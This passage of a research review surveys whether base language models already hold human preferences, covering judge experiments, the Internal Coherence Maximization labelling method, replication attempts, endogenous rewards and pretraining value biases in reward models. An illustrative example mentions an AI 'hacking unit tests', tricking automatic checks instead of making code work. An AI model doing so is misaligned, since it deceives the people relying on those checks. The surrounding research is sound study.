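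| Real text scored above scrambled text | Llama 8B, base | Llama 8B, tuned | Gemma 12B, base | Gemma 12B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 99% | 99.6% | 75% | 99.9% |
| Public comments | 78% | 94% | 47% | 81% |
| Stories | 94% | 99% | 63% | 100% |

The base Gemma model failed on all three kinds of text, and the tuned one passed on all three. With 30 texts of each kind, the sampling error is about 6 points for mid-range rates, so the base model narrowly failed on papers, at 75%, but clearly failed on comments, at 47%.

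A lack of knowledge can hardly explain that failure. Predicting the next word depends heavily on word order, so a language model with 12 billion parameters should assign a far higher probability to real text than to shuffled words, and likelihood scoring would very likely have separated the two easily. The base model must have had the information but failed to use it when giving scores, and the same could happen with preferences.

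Spangher and colleagues conclude that base models of these sizes cannot apply written criteria. That seems too strong for Llama, whose base version passed on papers and stories and narrowly missed on comments. It only ever answered 0 or 10, but an average over 24 criteria can still take many values. The tuned Llama's scores varied little more, and it gave the same score in 95% of its judgements of stories. The researchers read Llama's scores from its written answers and Gemma's from token probabilities, so the difference between the two base models may also come from the method.

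These tests used identical prompts for the base and tuned versions, which could put the base models at a disadvantage. The team therefore also rewrote the instructions for each judge separately, without using the human labels:

1. The judge scores 80 texts on a criterion.
2. Another model sees the 12 highest-scored and 12 lowest-scored texts, but not the instruction, and writes its own definition of what separates them.
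3. The judge scores the texts again using this definition.
4. The instruction is good if the two sets of scores rank the remaining 56 texts similarly.

After three rounds, the researchers kept the best instruction for each criterion. This time they read every score from token probabilities.

| AUC with prompts fitted to each judge | Papers | Public comments | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B, base | 0.568 | 0.596 | 0.573 |
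| Gemma 12B, tuned | 0.668 | 0.653 | 0.646 |
| Llama 8B, base | 0.570 | 0.638 | 0.601 |
| Llama 8B, tuned | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.592 |

Better prompts raised the base Llama's AUC by up to 0.04 and the base Gemma's by no more than 0.01. The tuned versions still scored 0.05 to 0.10 higher in most cases, but on stories the two versions of Llama did about equally well. Rewriting the instructions hardly changes the results for a model that gives every text the same score, and a base model may need worked examples more than clearer instructions.

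The scores from all four models, base and tuned, contained some information about the labels. For the base models, this information may have little to do with quality, because the statistical model can use any regularity in the scores, such as a tendency to score long texts higher.

Tuning turns the model into a usable judge and may also add knowledge of the field. Spangher and colleagues argue that no comparison of base and tuned models at these sizes can separate these two effects, so they do not treat the gap between the models as a measure of what tuning teaches about people's preferences. The labels also differ from ordinary preference labels, since nobody compared two responses to the same request.

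### What each side can conclude

Anthropic's results and LLaMA's helpfulness labels support the view that pretraining already teaches models much of what people prefer, because they show that large base models can often tell a better response from a worse one without training on preference labels. They don't show that base models agree with people on close pairs as often as tuned models do. Labels can also still add a good deal, since even with 52 billion parameters, Anthropic's pretrained models did worse than its preference models.

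Reward models also provide evidence that pretraining matters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian et al., 2026) studied ten leading open reward models. Those built on Llama favoured words associated with agency, such as achievement and competence, while those built on Gemma favoured words associated with communion, such as warmth and friendship. The difference remained when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and the researchers traced it to the token probabilities of the pretrained models. Base models therefore have biases that preference training does not erase. The difference between Llama and Gemma also suggests that pretraining does not simply teach models what people prefer. The study did not measure which of the two is closer to human labels.

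The failures of LLaMA and Gemma suggest that base models with up to about 12 billion parameters are often poor judges when researchers simply ask them for a verdict. These failures are weak evidence that the models lack the relevant knowledge. LLaMA 7B could write both harmless and harmful responses, although it failed to tell them apart as a judge, and Gemma failed to recognize shuffled words.

The number of labels a model needs would be better evidence of whether labels teach it something new. If labels only elicit what a model already represents, a small number should be enough. Spangher and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict story upvotes from the text, and its AUC rose from 0.714 with 6,000 labelled stories to 0.787 with 24,000 and 0.802 with about 77,000. The large gain after the first 6,000 suggests that the model was still learning about readers' tastes. Upvotes are an unusual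 label, though, because the time and order of posting alone predicted them with an AUC of 0.829. The model may therefore have partly learned which texts tend to be posted at good times.

Askell and colleagues also found that when quality was a matter of degree, as with Reddit summaries, training models on comparisons worked much better than training them only to imitate good examples. The two methods differed little on pass-or-fail questions, such as whether code works. Preference labels usually record judgements of degree, so a model that learns from them benefits from seeing worse responses as well as better ones.

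The strongest evidence against latent agreement would be a large base model that, with a suitable prompt and both orders averaged, passes the control task but still matches far fewer preference labels than its tuned version. Neither Gemma nor LLaMA meets these conditions. The evidence would be even stronger if a version with only supervised tuning did no better than the base model, because the gap would then have to come from training on preferences.

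If learning the answer format closed the gap in agreement between base and tuned models, that would be evidence against the view that preference labels have to teach models what people like. Researchers could test this by giving a base model worked examples from an unrelated task, such as choosing the correct one of two sums, or by briefly training it on such questions. The examples would teach it to answer with a letter without revealing which responses people prefer. If its agreement with people then rose to the level of the tuned version, it must have learned what it needed during pretraining. If it passed the unrelated task but its agreement stayed low, it would more likely lack knowledge of people's preferences.

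## Recovering preferences from base models without human labels

A base model that does badly when asked which of two responses is better may still have learned what people prefer. Researchers have tried to recover this knowledge without human labels in two ways. One is to have the model label many comparisons itself and search for the most consistent set of labels. The other is to calculate a reward from the model's next-token predictions.

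### Internal Coherence Maximization step by step

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a labelling method that presents each comparison as a claim that is either true or false. In one item from the Alpaca comparisons, a user asks for a sudoku puzzle. Response A says that a puzzle is attached, and Response B explains how a sudoku grid works. The prompt then gives the claim "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and the model assigns probabilities to "True" and "False". The opposite claim, that B is better than A, is a separate item.

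The search for labels has five steps, and the algorithm repeats steps 2 to 5 many times:

1. Pick eight claims at random and label each one True or False at random.
2. Pick another claim, which may already have a label. Claims whose opposite has a label get priority.
3. Put all the other labelled claims in the prompt as examples, and give this claim the label that the model finds more probable.
4. Repair contradictions. A and B cannot each beat the other, so if two opposite claims have the same label, try the permitted combinations and choose the one with the best score.
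5. Compare the score of the whole set before and after the change. Keep any change that raises the score, and occasionally keep one that lowers it.

The score of a set of labels D is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

where P(D) = Σ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims)

P(D) is the mutual predictability, which is high when the model can guess each label from the others. I(D) is the number of contradictions. The constant α sets the balance between the two, and Wen and colleagues started it at 50.

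Accepting some changes that lower the score keeps the search from getting stuck early. With the team's settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at the first step, 6% at the hundredth and 2% at the thousandth. The number of starting labels is a compromise. With none, the model can't infer the task and labels claims almost at random. When the team gave every claim a starting label, the search often got stuck in a bad arrangement.

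### The four-statement example

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Hacking unit tests means tricking the automatic checks on a program instead of making the program work. Four claims have 16 possible sets of labels. Exactly one of claims 1 and 2 must be true, and exactly one of claims 3 and 4, which leaves four sets. The probabilities in this table are invented, and for simplicity each of the four labels in a set has the same one:

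| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | P(D) | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

Wen and colleagues expect the labels in the first row to score highest. The labels in the second row also follow a single rule, but that rule treats "more harmless" as "more harmful". A model can learn this reversed rule from examples, but with less confidence, so the score is lower. The labels in the third row follow no single rule, and each is hard to predict from the others.

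The last row has the best score even though it contains two contradictions, each of which the formula counts twice. Labelling everything True makes every label easy to predict, and with α at 50 the penalty for contradictions is too small to offset this. Wen and colleagues similarly report that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions in the labels, so they added the repair step, which turns the last row into one of the permitted sets.

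### The Alpaca experiment

The main preference test used the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, with 2,048 Alpaca comparisons for training and 933 for testing. The correct answer for each test comparison was the majority choice of four people. Without examples, the base model was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, even with the assistant prompt from Askell and colleagues.

The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) the base model on three sets of labels for the same kind of data. They did the same for two other tasks: spotting false answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama).

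| Labels used for fine-tuning | Alpaca | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 68.0% | 90.9% | 77.0% |
| Human or correct labels | 65.5% | 92.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o, majority of ten answers | 65.2% | 81.9% | 75.1% |

On Alpaca, the human training labels came from one crowd worker per comparison. Llama's own labels were at least as useful, although Llama had seen no human choices. They may also have been better, but this is less certain. With 933 test comparisons, each rate has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. The error on the 2.5-point gap between the two fine-tuned models would also be about 1.5 points if they gave different answers on a fifth of the comparisons.

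Training on human labels is also a weak baseline because the labels are noisy. One person matches the majority of three others on only 66% of Alpaca comparisons, so many of the 2,048 training labels contradict what most people would have chosen.

These percentages are for fine-tuned models. Wen and colleagues also report many-shot prompting, in which they left the base model's weights unchanged and put as many labelled comparisons as possible in the prompt, up to 160 for Alpaca. They used it to test whether ICM's labels are better than their accuracy suggests. For each dataset, they made a second set of labels with the same accuracy but with the errors placed at random. Prompts with ICM's labels did substantially better than prompts with the random-error labels. ICM's errors must therefore follow patterns that are natural for the model, which makes the labels easier to learn from. These patterns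 also mean that training will not average the errors out.

Consistency alone does not explain the result on Alpaca. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022, looks inside the model for a direction along which a claim and its negation get opposite values. It does not use how well labels predict each other, and it reached only 53% on Alpaca.

### Reward models without human labels

Wen and colleagues then tried the method on the base version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The model labelled 5,000 comparisons by choosing the more helpful, harmless and honest response in each. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model trained on Anthropic's human labels.

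Anthropic's reward model for Claude 4 Opus gave the two assistants about the same average score. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and coding. No people compared the two, so these scores from another Claude reward model are only indirect evidence of which assistant people would choose.

Reward models trained on 5,000 ICM-labeled comparisons reached 69% accuracy on RewardBench when built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and 79% when built from Claude 4 Sonnet. This was slightly better than training on human labels for Haiku, but worse for Sonnet. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

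Anthropic's June 2025 summary of the first version of this work described an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which the reward model trained without human labels outperformed the one trained with them. The later Sonnet result suggests that this finding is less general. The stronger base model produced better labels, but it also gained more from human labels.

### Preferences the method misses

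To find a preference that ICM could not recover, the researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and they always labeled that poem better. They told the base Llama 70B only to judge which poem was better. With ICM, the model did no better than guessing.

Wen and colleagues designed this task to be impossible, but the failure still shows the method's limits. The method finds the distinction that a model already associates with the word "better". It will usually miss a company's house style or one labeller's taste, unless many other people share it.

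On Alpaca, the method also depends on the rule against contradictions. Without it, the search nearly always ended with the same label on every claim. The rule uses no human judgements, but it does build in the fact that exactly half of the claims are true.

Another concern is contamination, since the base model may have seen the human labels during pretraining. Dubois and colleagues published the Alpaca comparisons in 2023, a year before Meta released Llama 3.1, and Meta has not disclosed the training text. Wen and colleagues give several reasons to think contamination is not a serious problem. Llama's zero-shot accuracy was close to guessing, which would be strange if it had memorized the labels, and the comparisons used for the Claude assistants were not in Claude's pretraining data. The Claude experiments are stronger evidence because Llama's zero-shot prompt had a flaw.

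### Attempts to replicate ICM

The flaw was a space at the end of the prompt, which Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found while trying to reproduce the results for *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. Llama's tokens for words usually include the space before the word, so a prompt that already ends in a space makes a number more likely to come next. For example, after "The capital of France is" followed by a space, Llama continued with a distance in kilometres instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and accuracy with randomly labelled examples more.

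The team had trouble reproducing ICM. They ran the published code on Alpaca with settings that Wen and colleagues had confirmed. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had finished a batch of 256. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping at the peak is impractical because identifying it requires human labels. One member of the original team had earlier reproduced the findings with different code on the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the failure may lie in the published code or its settings rather than in the idea.

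ICM is also slow because each step has to recalculate the probability of every label assigned so far. Labelling 256 items with Llama 70B took hours on four Nvidia H200 chips.

Shrivastava and colleagues therefore tested which parts of ICM matter, using simpler and cheaper procedures:

- Random examples: put a few examples with random labels in the prompt.
- Bootstrapping: use the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next.
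- Consistency: of two opposite claims, mark the one the model finds more likely as True and the other as False.

On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the base model, Llama, within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. A random label contains no information about which response people prefer, so the example can only have shown Llama what the task was and how to answer. This comparison comes close to separating knowledge of the answer format from knowledge of people's preferences, and it shows that the format was the main obstacle behind Llama's near-chance zero-shot score on Alpaca.

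Fine-tuning on the model's zero-shot predictions, corrected with the consistency rule alone, gave nearly the same accuracy on Alpaca as fine-tuning on human labels. The rule cancels any general tendency to answer "True", much like asking a judge twice with the order swapped. Across the datasets, bootstrapping and consistency together closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the model before fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on human or correct labels.

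The TruthfulQA results warrant more caution than the Alpaca results because the TruthfulQA consistency rules leaked information about the correct labels, while the Alpaca rule did not. On TruthfulQA, both teams used the correct labels to decide which answers had to get the same label, so one obviously false answer could determine the labels of several harder ones.

All of these comparisons used about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on human or correct labels improved accuracy by about another 10 points on Alpaca and GSM8K. The methods without human labels mostly did not improve, and some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy. The team had not tested ICM at this size. They conclude that a small number of labels mainly elicits what the model already knows, while a large number probably teaches it something new.

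### Why coherent labels can still be wrong

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why methods like ICM work. It defines coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model assigns to all its answers together. A more probable set of answers can be specified with a shorter description to someone who already has the model. Choosing the most coherent set therefore favors simple explanations, which is a form of regularization that protects against fitting noise. The pretrained model is a good standard of simplicity because it approximates the process that produced human text better than any other available model.

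On this account, ICM's labels are a good guess given everything in the pretraining text. If that text supports a different distinction from the one the researchers intend, the labels will reflect the distinction in the text.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that unsupervised methods often recover a different distinction from the one requested. The researchers gave base Llama models data that could be sorted in two ways and specified one in the prompt. When they asked which political statements were factually correct, almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. In another test, the prompt for a mathematics problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two solutions. The character's choice was random, but mentioning it lowered the accuracy of most methods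 by more than 10 points.

The team did not run ICM because of its cost. Instead, they used bootstrapping, which gives labels of similar accuracy, and several methods that read the model's internal activations. Bootstrapping did better than the others in one test, where the task was to identify sexually explicit online comments. Most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, but bootstrapping's labels matched sexual explicitness more closely.

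Preference labels are prone to this kind of mistake because "better" can refer to many features at once. If a base model detects a response's length or formality more readily than its usefulness, the most coherent labels may reflect length or formality instead.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political statements about what ought to happen, which have no agreed answer. A good method should be less confident about the political statements, but all the methods were about equally confident on both. The methods' scores therefore poorly predict which comparisons people would disagree on.

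### Moral judgements

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, January 2026) applied ICM to moral questions using four base models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and OLMo 2 13B from the Allen Institute for AI. On 2,024 everyday judgements from the Commonsense Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels matched people's at least 81% of the time for every model. The tuned chat versions of the same models did worse, even with many examples in the prompt. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels.

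On ETHICS, a dataset that divides moral questions by theory, the results were much less even:

| | Llama 8B, zero-shot | Llama 8B, ICM | Mistral 7B, zero-shot | Mistral 7B, ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 65% | 86% | 67% | 96% |
| Utilitarianism | 52% | 60% | 49% | 60% |

For Llama 70B, ICM raised accuracy on the utilitarian questions from 76% to 82%. These questions may be hard because they are comparisons, whereas the others concern a single action or statement. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest instead that they are hard because they require weighing consequences for different people, but their example, judging which of two pleasant afternoons with a younger brother was more pleasant, hardly requires that. Because they are comparisons, the utilitarian questions are also the most like preference labels, and the smaller models answered only 60% of them correctly.

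The high scores on the other questions come from judgements that most people share. ETHICS kept items on which, for example, four of five annotators agreed, and discarded ambiguous ones. The annotators lived in the United States, Canada and Britain. Both datasets predate the models, so contamination is possible here too.

Alizadeh and colleagues also measured social bias with 8,094 statements that combine 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, for example "poor people have the right to own property". The base models mislabelled 12.0% of the statements, the chat models 9.9% and ICM 4.1%. But the correct answer for each right is the same for every group, which gives an advantage to a method that rewards predictable labels. The lower error rate is therefore weak evidence that ICM uncovers fairer judgements.

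In the last experiment, the team used ICM to label 4,000 Norm Bank items, trained a first reward model on them, and used that model to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 training items. The final reward model matched people's moral judgements on 71% to 75% of new items, close to the result for a model trained only on human labels. ICM scored 81% on its own sample, so some accuracy may have been lost after the ICM step.

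### A reward from next-token training

ICM needs a search to find out what a base model prefers. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that every model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward model, the "endogenous reward". Their proof relies on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would make an observed behaviour sensible. In this case, the behaviour is writing text one token at a time.

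Let s be the text so far, a the next token, and Q(s, a) the logit that the model gives that token. The value of a text is

V(s) = α × ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

and the reward for writing token aₜ after text sₜ is

r(sₜ, aₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)

Here α is a positive constant that sets the scale. Li and colleagues proved that the logits that best predict the next token also solve a standard inverse reinforcement learning problem, so the same training yields both a text predictor and a reward.

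For whole responses, the result is less new than it sounds. The logit equals α times the token's log-probability, plus V(sₜ). When we add up the rewards for all the tokens, each intermediate V appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and they cancel:

r(response) = α × ln p(response | request) + V(s₁)

The last term depends only on the request, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same request, and the response with the higher probability gets the higher reward. In theory, the endogenous reward therefore makes the same predictions as likelihood scoring with a sum of log-probabilities, and it has the same bias toward short texts.

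The proof adds a condition under which this score would match people's preferences. The people who wrote the training text must have chosen each token according to the true reward, so that better continuations are more common in exactly the right proportion. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes this as assuming that the training data are near-optimal demonstrations by experts. It lists a second assumption, which holds for language models, that adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text.

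Web text violates the first assumption because much of it is spam, bad advice or careless writing. People also prefer responses they would rarely write themselves, such as a patient ten-step explanation. Supervised tuning on good demonstrations comes closer to satisfying the assumption than pretraining does.

Li and colleagues also proved a limit on the error. The predicted chance that a person prefers one response differs from the true chance by at most

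α × H × ε / 2

where H is the length of the responses in tokens and ε is the model's largest error in the log-probability of any token. With α = 1, responses of 200 tokens and an error of just 0.01, the limit is 1. Two probabilities can never differ by more than that, so for responses of ordinary length the guarantee says very little.

### Which models the reward experiments used

Testing a claim about pretraining requires base models, but Li and colleagues tested preferences with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had tuned on instructions and preferences. Their experiments can therefore show that the score works for a tuned model, but not whether the model's knowledge comes from pretraining or tuning.

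The table shows how often each method picked the correct response on RM-Bench, the dataset that varies the style of answers.

| | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7% | 56.7% | 53.2% | 91.2% | 70.2% |
| Best prompted version of the same model | 60.1% | 58.5% | 36.8% | 86.4% | 64.6% |
| Best trained reward model | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 95.7% | 70.1% |

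The average matches that of the best reward model trained on preference labels. Most of the advantage comes from chat. On the hardest pairs, where style favours the wrong response, the endogenous reward was right 49.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

The experiments also used a different score from the one in the proof, with less weight on later tokens, because Li and colleagues reasoned that early tokens influence everything that follows. In most tests each token counted 5% less than the one before, so the first 45 tokens had about 90% of the total weight in a long response. With unequal weights, the V terms no longer cancel. The score then depends on the general level of the logits at each position, which next-token training does not determine, since adding the same number to every logit at a position leaves the probabilities unchanged. The good results on chat may come as much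 from this weighting as from the theory, particularly if the first few words of a response reveal a lot about its quality.

One experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model without chat tuning. Reinforcement learning with its own endogenous reward raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. These benchmarks test mathematical ability rather than agreement with people. Wen and colleagues point out that Qwen models have also improved on such benchmarks with random rewards, so the gain is weak evidence that the endogenous reward is good.

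Another way to use ordinary text is to train a separate reward model on it. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* describes reward models trained on the beginnings and endings of web documents, mostly about mathematics. This training raised average accuracy on the second version of RewardBench by up to 7.7 points, and by up to 16.1 points on its mathematics questions. The documents contained useful information about quality, but the models needed further training to use it.

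### Whose preferences a base model holds

If pretraining taught every model what people in general prefer, different base models should have similar preferences. Christian and colleagues tested this with questions that have a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and repeated this with 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing instead of the greatest. They found that Llama-based reward models lean towards agency and Gemma-based ones towards communion.

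One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one starting from Gemma and the other from Llama. The first gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the second to variants of "Freedom". Across the ten reward models, the difference was moderate. For the Gemma-based models, an average of five of the ten highest-scoring tokens were communion words and none were agency words. For the Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were communion words and 2.3 were agency words. The Llama-based models therefore lean towards agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones, and both groups give high scores to words about love and friendship.

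The pretrained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same split. Agency words were relatively more probable answers for Llama and communion words for Gemma, and the pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. Among the tuned versions, the difference between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with model size.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models to see how much preference data would remove the difference. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons largely closed it. The same number did not close the gap between either model and Qwen, which leans even more towards communion than Gemma does. These reward models started from instruction-tuned versions, so the evidence that the values go back to pretraining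 comes from the token probabilities.

Each base model has therefore learned some mixture of the values in its training text, which probably depends on what text the developer collected and how heavily each part was weighted. ICM's labels reflect one base model's learned notion of "better", so a Gemma model might label some of the same comparisons differently from a Llama model. These differences may hardly matter on Alpaca, where most requests have little to do with love or freedom, but they would matter more for advice about a career or a marriage.

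A base model can also represent the values of groups other than the one it favours by default. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies ICM to the opinions of particular personas and countries. On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from many countries, accuracy was 71.7% with examples labelled by ICM and 71.2% with the same examples and people's real answers. Equally accurate but less coherent labels did worse, as Wen and colleagues had also found.

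Results differed widely between countries, which the average does not show. Compared with zero-shot prompting, accuracy rose substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not change significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil. ICM makes a model's predictions of a country's opinions more consistent, which helps only if those predictions were roughly right to begin with.
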